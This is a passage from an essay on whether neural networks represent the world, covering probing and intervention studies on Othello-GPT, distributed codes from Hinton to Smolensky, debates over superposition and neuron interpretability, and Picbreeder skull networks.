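The measure of reading was the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. The probe reached at least 0.99 on this measure for every model from step 1,000 onwards. The largest model's output started at 0.52, barely above chance, and passed 0.9 only at the last stage. Adding the probe's direction had no detectable effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and stage. Of the other five, it moved the output the wrong way in four, all within the first 2,000 steps, and helped in one.

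Over training, the largest model's activations came to vary 57 times as strongly along the probe's direction, but pushing activations along that direction changed the answer score by no more than 0.016 in any model. Xun concludes that representations form well before later computation uses them. A smaller replication on two sizes of another model family, OLMo-2, found a weaker version of the same pattern.

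The evidence for a lag is weaker than the paper's title suggests. A lag means that the effect eventually appears, but here it almost never did. The single positive result, in the largest model at step 8,000, had disappeared by step 16,000, and about two of the 48 comparisons would be expected to pass the threshold by chance. In the two largest models, the experiment's noise was larger than the largest effect in the study. The near-perfect reading at step 1,000 also needs to be compared with a floor like Garg's, because the target may have been obvious from the wording of the prompts.

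The results count against assuming that a direction that is good for reading is also good for steering. Xun suggests that a probe may be reliable for monitoring a model and still be useless for controlling it. But even when steering along one direction fails, the model may still use the information, because later layers may draw on it through a different combination of activations, which a push along the probe's direction would leave almost unchanged.

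## A network trained on Othello moves: testing whether it uses the board it encodes

In Xun's experiments, pushing a language model's activations along a probe's direction almost never had the expected effect. The same technique works very well on a small network trained on Othello. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. The player with more discs at the end wins.

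In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model to continue lists of Othello moves. The model, Othello-GPT, has eight layers and 60 possible tokens, one for each square that is empty at the start. It began with random weights and saw only lists such as "C5, C6", which don't show that those squares are neighbours or that discs change colour. In the main training set of 20 million games, a program chose every move at random from the legal ones, so the network could learn which moves are legal but not which are good.

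After training, the move the network rated most likely was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. For a version trained on a much smaller set of championship games, the figure was 5.17%. Li and colleagues also trained a version without any games that open with C5, one of black's four possible first moves. When tested on a normal mixture of games, its error rate was only 0.02%.

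Yetman argues from this last result that Othello-GPT cannot be a look-up table, because a table would have no entries for the missing games. The result rules out a table of whole games, but not a collection of rules that each use only part of a game. Some boards in the missing games were also not new, because different orders of moves can lead to the same board, as Li and colleagues point out.

### Reading the board

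Li and colleagues looked for a world model in the sense of information about the current state of the board, not about how moves change it. They trained probes to predict from the network's activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. Linear probes had an error rate of at least 20% at every layer, not much better than their rate of about 27% on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer had an error rate of 1.7% at the best layer. On the untrained network, the same kind of probe was wrong about a quarter of the time, so it wasn't computing the changes of colour by itself.

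Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board was essentially nonlinear. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that this conclusion depended on how the probe labelled the discs. They labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). On the same trained network, a linear probe using these labels classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with about 75% using black and white.

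Labelling discs "mine" and "yours" differs from labelling them black and white only by whose turn it is, but a linear probe can't convert one to the other. Suppose one activation records whether the disc on D5 is "mine" and another records whether it is black's turn. The disc is black if both are true or both are false, and no weighted sum of the two activations can pick out those cases. The network doesn't need to combine them, because the rule for a legal move is the same for both players once discs are labelled "mine" and "yours". Some of the components that gather information from earlier moves use only one player's moves, which also fits this encoding.

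In Baker and colleagues' terms, the network makes a disc's ownership explicit but not its colour. Nanda and colleagues say that what counts as a natural feature may be "in the eye of the beholder". They imagine a unit in a physics model that tracks the square of the distance between two objects, which appears in Newton's law of gravity. Someone looking for distance would call the encoding nonlinear, while someone looking for squared distance would call it linear. The choice of description therefore affects which probes succeed but not what the network computes.

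Garg tested a predictor that used only which player placed each disc and ignored later changes of colour. It got 80% of squares right. The linear probe for black and white got 74%, so its accuracy is not evidence that the network tracks discs that change colour. The linear probe for "mine" and "yours" got 99%, closing 92% of the gap between a floor of 81% and a perfect score. A nonlinear probe for black and white closed 45% of the gap in Garg's test, though Li and colleagues' best nonlinear probe had been more accurate.

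In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extend the finding to seven kinds of language model trained on Othello, including versions of Llama and Mistral. They report that all seven learned the layout of the board, with up to 99% accuracy, and that the board features they learned were very similar.

The evidence of structural resemblance is weaker. A probe's weights contain a separate direction for each square. When Li and colleagues plotted these directions for the trained networks, the squares formed a distorted version of the board's grid. But probes on an untrained network also produced a jumbled grid, so training cannot explain all of the resemblance.

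### Changing one disc

To test whether the network uses the information the probes found, Li and colleagues changed the encoded board while keeping the list of moves the same.

Othello starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4, where the letter gives the row and the number the column. Suppose black opens with C5. This traps the white disc on D5, which turns black, leaving white with one disc, on E4, and three legal moves. An experimenter then alters the network's activations so that a probe reads D5 as white. If the network uses the encoded board to work out legal moves, its predictions for white should change as follows.

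| Move | Original board | With D5 changed to white |
|---|---|---|
| B5 | illegal | legal, traps C5 |
| C4 | legal, traps D4 | legal, traps D4 |
| C6 | legal, traps D5 | illegal |
| D3 | illegal | legal, traps D4 |
| E6 | legal, traps E5 | legal, traps E5 |
| F5 | illegal | legal, traps E5 |

Li and colleagues made such changes in small steps. With x as the activations and L as a measure of how far the probe's reading is from the desired board, each step is

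x ← x − α ∂L/∂x

where α sets the size of the step. In the version that worked best, they began at the fourth layer and repeated the change at every later one. Nanda and colleagues' linear probe made a simpler method possible:

x ← x + αp

Here p is the probe's direction for the square's new state. In the example, it is the direction for "D5 is mine", because white is about to move.

To score the result, the experimenter counts the legal moves on the altered board, five in this case, and takes the network's five most likely predictions. If these are B5, C4, C6, E6 and F5, there are two errors, because C6 is illegal and the legal move D3 is missing.

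Li and colleagues ran 1,000 tests on boards that legal play can reach. The network's original predictions averaged 2.68 errors when scored against the altered boards, and its predictions after the intervention averaged 0.12. Each wrong move predicted replaces a right one, so errors come in pairs, and an average of 0.12 means that the predictions were perfect for at least 94% of the boards. Nanda and colleagues' method reduced the average from 2.72 to 0.10. It could also erase a disc, which reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02.

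The altered board in the example cannot occur in a real game, because after any first move black has four discs and white has one. Li and colleagues tested another 1,000 boards that legal play cannot reach, and the average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network could not have learned what to do on these boards by seeing them in training.

The network can undo a change to the board it encodes. In one case, Li and colleagues altered a disc's encoded colour at the fifth layer, and by the next layer the probe showed the original colour again. The network stopped correcting the disc after they repeated the change at later layers. Nanda and colleagues also found that they had to intervene on enough layers to change the predictions. Later layers still have access to information about the moves, so they can restore a disc that an experimenter has altered at only one layer.

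The encoded board also does not explain every prediction. In the second half of a game, the network often identifies the legal moves before the layer where a probe can read the whole board correctly. By then most empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler method may be enough. But changing a disc in the encoded board late in the game still changed the predictions as expected, and the average number of errors fell from 1.99 to 0.11. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has several methods for finding legal moves, or that it makes a rough guess early and refines it using the board.

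### Local rules and a shared board

Some researchers have found that much of the network's computation consists of narrow rules. For example, Lin and colleagues reported in 2024 that if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, one neuron in an early layer helps mark B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs". Findings like this suggest that the network's apparent model of the board might only be a large collection of shortcuts.

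Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, searched automatically for rules that describe when individual neurons activate. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree, a series of up to four yes-or-no questions, to predict its activation from the state of the board, the latest move and the discs that had just changed colour. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. A typical rule might be that C6 is empty, D5 is "theirs" and E4 is "mine", which makes C6 a legal move along a diagonal.

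To test whether the network relies on these neurons, Singh and colleagues chose two patterns that could each make a move to a given square legal, such as a diagonal and a row. They switched off the neurons for the first pattern, then compared positions where that pattern made the move legal with positions where the second one did. For the 48 squares outside the centre of the board, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of the first group and 8% of the second. The neurons contribute to the rules that their trees describe, but the probability did not fall that far in most positions, so the network must have other ways of finding the same moves.

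Singh and colleagues' rules take the state of the board as their input, so they are not an alternative to a board model, as rules that worked directly from the list of moves would be. Trees that used the network's encoding of the board, as read by probes, performed about as well as trees that used the true board. The rule-like neurons are concentrated in layers 5 and 6, after earlier layers have built up the encoding of the board. Lin and colleagues' neuron belongs to that earlier stage and helps keep the encoding up to date.

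The intervention on D5 is also evidence that many rules share one board. Changing that disc should make C6 illegal and B5, D3 and F5 legal, which involves four different rules. If each rule had its own record of D5, changing one record would affect only one of the four. This is not conclusive, because the experimenters altered several layers at once and might have changed more than one record. But the directions they used came from probes trained only to read the board, not to find what each rule used.

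The network appears to have a single description of the board that many of its parts use, but to use it piecemeal. It has separate neurons for different squares and directions rather than one procedure for finding trapped discs anywhere on the board. Brooks's robots also had piecemeal procedures, but they lacked a shared description. Othello-GPT seems to have developed one without a designer building it in.

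In a further test, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained networks on pairs of games that use the same board but different rules. In one variant, only the two outermost discs in a trapped line change colour. In another, trapped discs disappear, and a player can move to any square next to one of their own discs. If the encoded board were only a by-product of one game's rules, we might expect a network that learned two games to encode two unrelated boards.

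Chawla and colleagues found that the networks mostly shared one encoding. The directions for ordinary Othello and for the first variant were nearly parallel in the early and late layers, with a similarity of about 0.95, where 1 means identical. For the variant with disappearing discs, the similarity was only about 0.67. Even so, directions from a probe trained on one game could be used to change the encoded board in the other almost as well as directions from that game's own probe.

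Chawla and colleagues also trained a network on Othello together with a copy of the game in which every square had a scrambled name. The directions encoding the board in the two versions had a similarity of about 0.03. After a rotation, which preserves the angles between directions, the similarity rose to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions treated the same way. When they fed in an ordinary game and applied one such rotation to the activations at almost any layer, the network predicted the corresponding moves under the scrambled names. The board's encoding therefore depends little on what the squares are called.

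The same list of moves can produce different boards under different rules. Chawla and colleagues report that the network's encodings of the board differ mainly at squares where the rules are likely to conflict, and that activity in the middle layers indicates which game is being played. By changing that activity, they could control which rules the network applied to an ambiguous list. The format of the board and the choice of rules are therefore partly separate, as in a program that uses one data structure for several games.

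### Is the encoded board a representation?

By Harding's three criteria, the activations represent the state of a square only if they carry information about it, the network uses that information to predict legal moves, and the activations can misrepresent it.

The probe for "mine" and "yours" satisfies the first criterion, and Garg's check shows that the information goes beyond who placed each disc. The interventions satisfy the second. As a control, Harding adds that changing one property should leave the probe readings for others unchanged, because the same activations might carry information about several properties. In the example, changing D5 should not affect the probes for C5 and E4. The low error rates suggest that the interventions usually met this condition, since disturbing the neighbouring squares would often have produced the wrong legal moves.

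The interventions also show what a misrepresentation would be like. After the change to D5, the network's activations indicate a white disc where the moves imply a black one, and the network predicts moves that would be legal if the disc were white. Because an experimenter caused this error, errors during normal play would be better evidence that the network can misrepresent the board by itself. About one in twenty predictions from the version trained on championship games was an illegal move, and researchers could check whether those moves would be legal on the board it had encoded. If they were, an error in the encoded board would explain the mistakes; otherwise, the fault would lie in how the network used the board.

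Herrmann and Levinstein consider a separate criterion for misrepresentation redundant for beliefs, and Yetman's conditions do not include one. Yetman takes the probes as evidence that the network has information about the board that it can exploit. He takes the interventions as evidence that the states carrying this information help cause the network's robust behaviour, and concludes that this behaviour depends partly on representations.

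Yetman considers a rival explanation in which the network matches a new game to similar ones and gives a similar answer, like a loose look-up table. Yetman replies that sorting inputs by shared features already requires storing something about those features, so this is one way of having representations, not an alternative to them. This reply doesn't establish that the Othello network represents the board. A system that grouped games by their last three moves would store features of move lists, but it might have nothing that stood for a disc on D5. The evidence against the rival explanation comes instead from the interventions on single discs.

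Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, raise a more basic doubt on the sceptic's behalf. Any model that learns to predict sequences from a complex process must summarise them with internal variables. If it does so efficiently, those variables will correlate with variables in the process. Finding such a correlation therefore does not show that the internal variable is about anything.

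Beckmann and Queloz require more than correlation. They cite Yetman and a 2026 paper by Williams for the view that a representation must have a causal role in the system's behaviour, and that the system must exploit it in a way that explains success. (Yetman's own condition is looser, since it also allows a representation to enable reliable failure.) They add that a state can have the function of representing something if a selection process kept it for that purpose. Training is such a process, because it strengthens whatever reduces prediction errors. If training preserved a state because it tracked square D5, then the state is in error when it indicates the wrong disc there.

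The sceptic can reply that training rewarded the network only for predicting moves. The list of moves determines the board, so any state that carries information about the board also carries information about the list. The state that researchers read as "D5 is black" may only summarise the earlier moves. Yetman leaves this possibility open and takes no position on whether language models represent the world or only features of text.

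The impossible boards make this reply less convincing. No legal list of moves leads to the altered board in the example, so the altered state cannot accurately summarise one. Yet the network predicts the moves that the rules allow on that board. The effect of changing D5 also depends on the other discs, which counts against calling the state an instruction, like the thermostat's "on". The change makes B5 legal only because C5 is black, and on a different board it would affect different moves. An observer can predict all these effects by reading the state as "D5 is white", while a list of instructions would have to cover each arrangement of discs separately.

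Haugeland's requirement that a representation stand in for something absent is harder to apply. The board never appears in the input, but the list of moves that determines it is always available, and the network seems to use that list to correct altered discs. A rat remembering where the cheese was, by contrast, has only its memory to rely on. Still, the list doesn't directly show whether D5 is black or white, and most of the evidence suggests that the network works this out and then uses the result. That is enough to call the encoded board a representation for the purpose of explaining the network's predictions. It does not show that the network understands Othello as a game with opponents and a winner, which training on random moves did not require it to learn.

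### Is the test circular?

Richens and colleagues think that using interventions to establish a world model risks circular reasoning. They say that changing a state and looking for a consistent change in behaviour relies on the system behaving competently under interventions. By Richens and Everitt's theorem, a system that adapts to enough changes in its environment must already have a causal model of it, so relying on that competence would assume the model the test is meant to establish.

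The objection would succeed if the researchers had assumed that the network would respond consistently, but in the Othello experiments they measured whether it did. If the predictions had stayed the same, as they usually did in Xun's experiments, or become random, there would have been many errors. A theorem that consistent behaviour requires a model would also justify inferring a model from that behaviour, so it does not make the inference circular. However, that theorem concerns changes in a system's environment, and the Othello researchers changed the network's internal state, so it applies to their experiments only by analogy.

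Richens and colleagues also worry that a supervised probe can make it unclear whether the world model is in the network, in the probe or partly in both. Li and colleagues trained their probes on the true state of every square, then used the same probes to alter the network. This is less of a worry for linear probes, which are too simple to compute the colour changes from a list of moves. Chawla and colleagues' results reduce it further, because a probe trained on only one game could alter the encoded board in another.

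Researchers risk circular reasoning when they explain failed interventions. Yetman points out that changing a state that the network uses may have no effect, because another part may be able to produce the same behaviour. Similarly, a house set alight by both a grease fire and lightning would still burn if someone had prevented one of them. This caution is reasonable, especially since Othello-GPT corrects altered discs and has several ways of finding legal moves. But if researchers took every success as evidence of a board and explained every failure by a hidden backup, no result could count against their view.

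If two parts of the network can each produce a prediction, disabling either one may change nothing. Researchers can test for such a backup by disabling both, which should change the prediction. They can also choose the layers and strength of an intervention on one set of games and then test it on another. Even then, the results would apply only to the kinds of change they had tried. Li and colleagues changed one disc at a time, and success with single discs does not guarantee that the network would predict legal moves after someone rearranged half the board.

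## Single neurons and distributed patterns: where in a network a representation lies

In the Othello network, an opponent's disc on D5 corresponds to a direction, which is a weighted combination of hundreds of activations, rather than to a single unit. Researchers have argued since the 1980s about whether distributed codes like this can support systematic thought, and more recently about whether single units are as hard to interpret as they look.

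### Hinton's family trees

Geoffrey Hinton's *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (1986) was an early demonstration that a network can develop a distributed code by itself. His network learned facts about two invented families of twelve people, one English and one Italian, whose family trees had the same shape. Given a person and a relationship, such as "Colin" and "aunt", the network had to turn on the output units for the right people, in this case Jennifer and Margaret.

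The input had one unit for each of the 24 people, so Colin's input was no more similar to his sister's than to an Italian grandfather's. These units fed into a group of only six, too few to give each person a unit. After training on 100 of the 104 facts, the network answered the other four correctly. One of the six units mainly distinguished English people from Italian ones, another tracked a person's generation, and a third tracked the branch of the family. The training data didn't label any of these features. The units for relationships learned matching features, for instance that an aunt belongs to the generation above, so the network could work out part of an answer to a question it hadn't been trained on.

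None of the six units stands for Colin by itself, and no weight stores the fact that Jennifer is his aunt, because each weight helps store many facts. The network's code for people is therefore distributed. Yet some units have jobs that are easy to describe, and one is nearly dedicated to generation. We therefore need to specify what a representation is of before asking whether it is distributed.

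### Who loves whom

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn objected in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) that such codes don't explain why anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They called this feature of thought systematicity. One would expect it if thoughts were made of symbols, since the two thoughts would use the same symbols in a different arrangement. A pattern that records only that John, Mary and loving are involved is the same for both thoughts.

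Hinton's network avoids this confusion by using one set of units for the person in the question and another for the person in the answer. But its representations of Colin in a question and Colin in an answer have nothing in common until training connects them. An engineer could teach the network that Jennifer is Colin's aunt and leave it unable to say that Colin is Jennifer's nephew. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that someone could train a network to be systematic. But they argued that nothing about networks leads us to expect this, so networks do not explain why people are systematic. They added that a network that manipulated symbols would only show how a brain implements the symbolic theory.

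Paul Smolensky replied with tensor products, which he set out in full in 1990. The network represents each role in a thought, and each thing that can fill a role, as a list of numbers. To bind a filler to a role, it multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other. It then adds the bindings together.

Suppose a network represents the role of lover as (1, 1), the role of loved one as (1, −1), John as (1, 2) and Mary as (3, 1). Each binding of a role to a person takes four units.

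| Thought | Lover's binding | Loved one's binding | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| John loves Mary | 1, 2, 1, 2 | 3, 1, −3, −1 | 4, 3, −2, 1 |
| Mary loves John | 3, 1, 3, 1 | 1, 2, −1, −2 | 4, 3, 2, −1 |

The first two units have the same values in both thoughts, but the last two differ. To identify the lover, a reader adds the first and third units and halves the result, then does the same with the second and fourth. For the first thought, this gives (4 − 2)/2 = 1 and (3 + 1)/2 = 2, and (1, 2) is John. Subtracting instead of adding identifies the person loved, which gives (3, 1), or Mary. The same steps work whoever fills the roles, so a network that can store and read one of these thoughts can also store and read the other.

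Fodor and Brian McLaughlin answered in 1990 that a written sentence about John contains the word "John", whereas the numbers that stand for John appear nowhere in the sum and so cannot cause anything. That seems too strict, because a later unit can recover John's numbers in one step and then do whatever it would have done if they had been stored separately. Their other objection still holds, because Smolensky showed only that a network can have a systematic code, and a trained network may not use one.

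### Squares and discs

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, looked for such a code in the Othello network. They treated the 64 squares as roles and the three possible states of a square (empty, "mine" or "yours") as fillers. Their probe first converts the network's activations into a grid of numbers, B, and then scores each pairing of a square s with a state c:

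score(s, c) = r_sᵀ B f_c

Here r_s is the list of numbers for the square and f_c is the list for the state. Training sets both lists and the weights that produce B.

The probe correctly identified the state of 99% of squares, matching ordinary linear probes while using 56,582 weights instead of their 98,304. Its lists for the squares followed the rows and columns of the board. Its lists for the states needed two numbers each, and varied mainly with whether the square was empty and whose disc was on it. When Lee and colleagues altered the bindings in 1,000 test positions, the network predicted the legal moves on the altered board with almost no errors. This worked even when they changed several squares at once, which earlier experimenters had not tried.

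Much of the saving in weights would be possible whatever the network represented, though, because only the differences between the three scores for a square matter. Any linear probe could therefore use two directions per square instead of three, which alone would cut the weights from 98,304 to 65,536. The rest of the saving comes from describing each square with 52 numbers instead of 64, which is modest evidence that the squares share a common scheme. With all 64 numbers, the probe reproduced the directions of the ordinary linear probes almost exactly, but a probe that large could reproduce any set of directions.

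The changes to several squares are better evidence, because they show that the network's encoding of one disc doesn't depend much on what else is on the board. Fodor and Pylyshyn would still ask whether the network processes the discs systematically. It has separate neurons for finding legal moves on different squares and in different directions, so it may use a systematic code in a rather unsystematic way.

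### Explicit to which reader?

Someone who inspects one unit at a time can't find John in Smolensky's sums, but a reader that can add the units' activities together can. David Kirsh argued more generally, in *When Is Information Explicitly Represented?* (1990), that explicitness is a matter of how quickly and easily the system can get at the information and use it, which depends on the system's own ways of reading. People tend instead to call information explicit when they can see it, as they can see a word on a page.

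The number fifteen is 1111 in binary and 120 in base three. A reader can tell whether it is odd from the last binary digit, but would have to do some arithmetic on the binary numeral to tell whether it is divisible by three. In base three, the last digit is enough to tell whether it is divisible by three. Both numerals determine both facts, but each makes only one of them explicit to a reader who looks at the last digit.

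*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) shows the same thing with a distributed code in a small network. One of the network's tasks is to compute whether two inputs, each 0 or 1, are the same. One unit outputs the first input minus the second, or zero if the result is negative. Another likewise outputs the second minus the first. The first unit is zero both when the inputs match and when the second input is larger, so an observer who reads only that unit cannot tell these cases apart. Adding the two units distinguishes them, because the sum is 0 when the inputs match and 1 when they differ.

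Taking a weighted sum of several units does not always recover what they represent, either. One of the evolved Markov brains stored a bit across two units in a way that a linear probe, which relies on such a sum, could not recover, although a single logic gate in that brain could.

Explicitness thus depends on the reader, but that doesn't make it a matter of the observer's choice, because the parts of a network that read a code are as much a fact about the network as the code is. Problems arise when an observer supplies a reader that the network lacks. Geiger and colleagues warn that looser rules for matching a system's states to a description may allow too many claims about what the system represents.

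### More features than units

By 2022, researchers who looked at single units in trained networks had found many that seemed to have several unrelated jobs. Anthropic (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, gives the standard example, a unit in the image classifier Inception v1 that responds both to the faces of cats and to the fronts of cars. Such units are called polysemantic. (Researchers usually call the units "neurons", although they are much simpler than the cells in a brain.)

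The leading explanation was superposition, which Elhage and colleagues developed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). On this account, a network has more features to represent than it has neurons, where a feature is anything about the input worth tracking. It therefore represents each feature as a direction across several neurons, and these directions overlap. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* illustrates this with a small case in which two neurons represent five concepts.

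Suppose the two neurons' activations are the horizontal and vertical coordinates of a point, and the five features are snow, taxes, violins, whales and bread, with directions 72 degrees apart. A later unit reads a feature by measuring how far the point lies in that feature's direction, and ignores any distance up to 0.31.

| Feature | Direction | Reading when the text is about snow | Reading when it is about snow and violins |
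|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 0° | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| Taxes | 72° | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Violins | 144° | −0.81 | 0.19 |
| Whales | 216° | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| Bread | 288° | 0.31 | −0.50 |

The code works perfectly when snow occurs alone, but when snow and violins occur together, the network misses both and registers taxes. Such a code works only if the features rarely occur together or the network has many more neurons, because a space with many dimensions has room for a huge number of directions that barely overlap.

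Neither of the two neurons represents anything in particular. The horizontal one is strongly active for snow, weakly active for taxes and bread, and negative for violins and whales. If real networks work like this, inspecting single neurons won't show what a network represents, and researchers have to recover the directions first. Most have used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that learn to rebuild the original network's activations from a long list of features, using only a few at a time.

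### Were the neurons readable all along?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread the evidence for superposition, some of which he had helped to find. He retrained Inception v1 at the same size and on the same data, but with design changes that help deep layers learn. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to between 99% and 100%. When he trained smaller versions, the neurons covered broader categories, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car, whereas under superposition one would expect a shortage of neurons to force unrelated things together.

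Cammarata thinks the neuron that responds to cats and cars detects a V shape common to both, according to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026) of an article in *MIT Technology Review*.

Cammarata also made a preliminary audit of a language model, Qwen3-32B, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. He estimates that about 90% of these half-neurons have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He thinks neurons that look polysemantic have often just broadened during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters in sequence.

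Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many of a neuron's weaker activations are included. The definition of one job is the weak point, because a broad enough description can cover almost anything, just as "a face or a face-like outlet" made an apparent mistake count as a correct response. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' internal processes.

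A description of a neuron is more convincing if it can be used to predict the neuron's activity. Cammarata's colleagues tested this in November on another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron, and a second model used only that description to tell passages that activate the neuron from random passages, with 95% accuracy. This is an easy test, because random text is usually about something else. In a harder test, the second model had to simulate a neuron's activations token by token. Switching off a neuron makes the network's predictions worse, and substituting the simulated activations reversed 73% of the recoverable damage. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

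They also found that the network hardly uses most of its neurons at any given moment. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the activations they studied to zero raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. Arora, Wu and colleagues had already reported something similar in January 2026, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They found that neurons gave as sparse a description as autoencoder features, and that about a hundred neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a grammar task.

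A small share of a large network is still a lot of neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Each neuron could still be readable, but a complete account of a single prediction would have to include a very large number of them.

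In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic studied both what activates a neuron and what the neuron contributes to the model's output. In a language model, each token has a running list of numbers, called the residual stream, that every layer reads and adds to. A neuron adds one fixed vector to this list, multiplied by its own activation. Shone and Dunlap interpreted these vectors with the J-lens, a method for reading out concepts in a model's intermediate layers. The J-lens averages Jacobians over many positions in text (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*). A Jacobian is a table of how much each output number would change if each input number changed slightly.

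One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B was active for a question about a password-cracking program, John the Ripper, and for a question about the author of the fourth Gospel, and both times it pushed the output towards "John". An observer who looked only at these inputs would call the neuron polysemantic. An automatic description of what activates it did not mention John.

Shone and Dunlap report three results:

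- In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.
- When they moved a neuron's output to a different layer, it kept roughly the same meaning across most layers.
- To make the model get a fact wrong, they usually had to change many neurons, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact.

The last result resembles Hinton's network, which also spread each fact over units with describable roles. The 1% figure is easier to misread, because it applies to what a neuron adds on one occasion. A neuron could pass this test and still serve quite different purposes at different times. Even "John" is not obviously one concept, since the program and the evangelist have little in common besides the name. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a companion study of safety applications,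 found that adding single neurons' vectors steered a model about as well as directions that researchers had trained for the purpose, so the readings do correspond to effects.

This work makes it hard to maintain that single neurons in language models are mostly meaningless, but it gives little reason to doubt that there is superposition in the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the stream but not in the neurons, partly because the stream needs it much more and partly because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. The sizes support this. Llama-3.1-8B has more than 450,000 neurons, which all add their vectors to a stream of 4,096 numbers, so those vectors cannot all be perpendicular. Most of the probes for places and truth read the residual stream, and nothing found in 2026 suggests that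 researchers should have looked for a single number there.

### Two networks, one picture

A network can also produce exactly the right output from parts that make little sense. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared small networks that draw pictures. Each network takes a pixel's position and returns its colour, so running it for every position produces an image.

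Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by picking the ones they liked from a set of random variations. One of these networks draws a skull. Kumar and colleagues used gradient descent, the standard training method, to teach a network with the same layout to draw the same skull. The two pictures were almost identical.

The difference appeared when they changed one weight at a time. In the bred network, one weight opened and closed the skull's mouth, and another made an eye wink. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted parts of the picture without producing a recognisable variation on a skull. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured and entangled. It is fractured because the network splits up what could be a single regularity, such as the symmetry of the face, and entangled because changing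 one feature disturbs others.

They suspect that large models have the same problem, but this experiment is weak evidence for it. The trained network only had to reproduce one picture, which didn't require it to treat a mouth as a unit. The bred network came from a long series of networks that produced other pictures, each selected by a person. The Othello network was also trained by gradient descent, but on 20 million different games, and changing one disc in its internal representation of the board had consistent effects on many moves. The variety of the task may therefore matter more than the method of training.

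"Representation" also has a loose sense here. Neither network receives any information about skulls, so neither could be mistaken about a skull the way a rat can be mistaken about cheese. The networks differ in how they organise the drawing.

Even so, the experiment shows that an observer cannot learn everything about a network's representations from its outputs. Nobody could tell the two networks apart by looking at the skulls. Likewise, a method that recovers a world model from an agent's choices would give the same result for any two agents that made the same choices. More varied tests would help in practice, because a system with fractured representations is more likely to fail when a task changes in a way its training did not cover. But two systems could match on every input anyone tried and still differ inside, which would matter to anyone who wanted to modify them. A designer could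 open the skull's mouth by adjusting one weight in the bred network, but would probably have to retrain the other network.

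## Networks trained on taxi routes, orbits and Sudoku: does the inside mirror the world?

Two networks can draw the same skull and be organised quite differently inside. According to one influential theory, a system has a representation when it uses a structural resemblance between its internal states and the world. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, give the example of the rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain where particular cells are active when the animal is in particular places in a maze. The closer two places are, the more strongly their cells tend to be active together, so the relations among the cells resemble the layout of the maze.

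An old objection is that resemblance is everywhere. For example, the robot that remembers which of sixteen cups holds food gives each cup a random pattern. An observer could list the patterns in the order of their cups and call one pattern "earlier" than another if it is higher on the list. The patterns would then have the same order as the cups, but only because the observer arranged them that way. If such a match were enough, almost anything could represent almost anything else.

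Building on work by the philosophers Peter Godfrey-Smith and Nicholas Shea, Gładziejewski and Miłkowski answer that a resemblance counts only if the system can exploit it. On their account, if an experimenter made the rat's internal map less like the maze, the rat should find food less often. A closer match should help it find food more often, at least until the map became too detailed to be worth using. Resemblance depends on both the map and the maze, so the experimenter could also reduce it by moving the walls and leaving the brain alone. The observer's list fails this test because rewriting it would not affect whether the robot found the food.

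### A taxi network without a street map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The true map is known and has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 stretches of street. Each training example gave a start, a destination and a list of moves such as "north, east, east". One network learned from shortest routes and another from routes that wandered at random.

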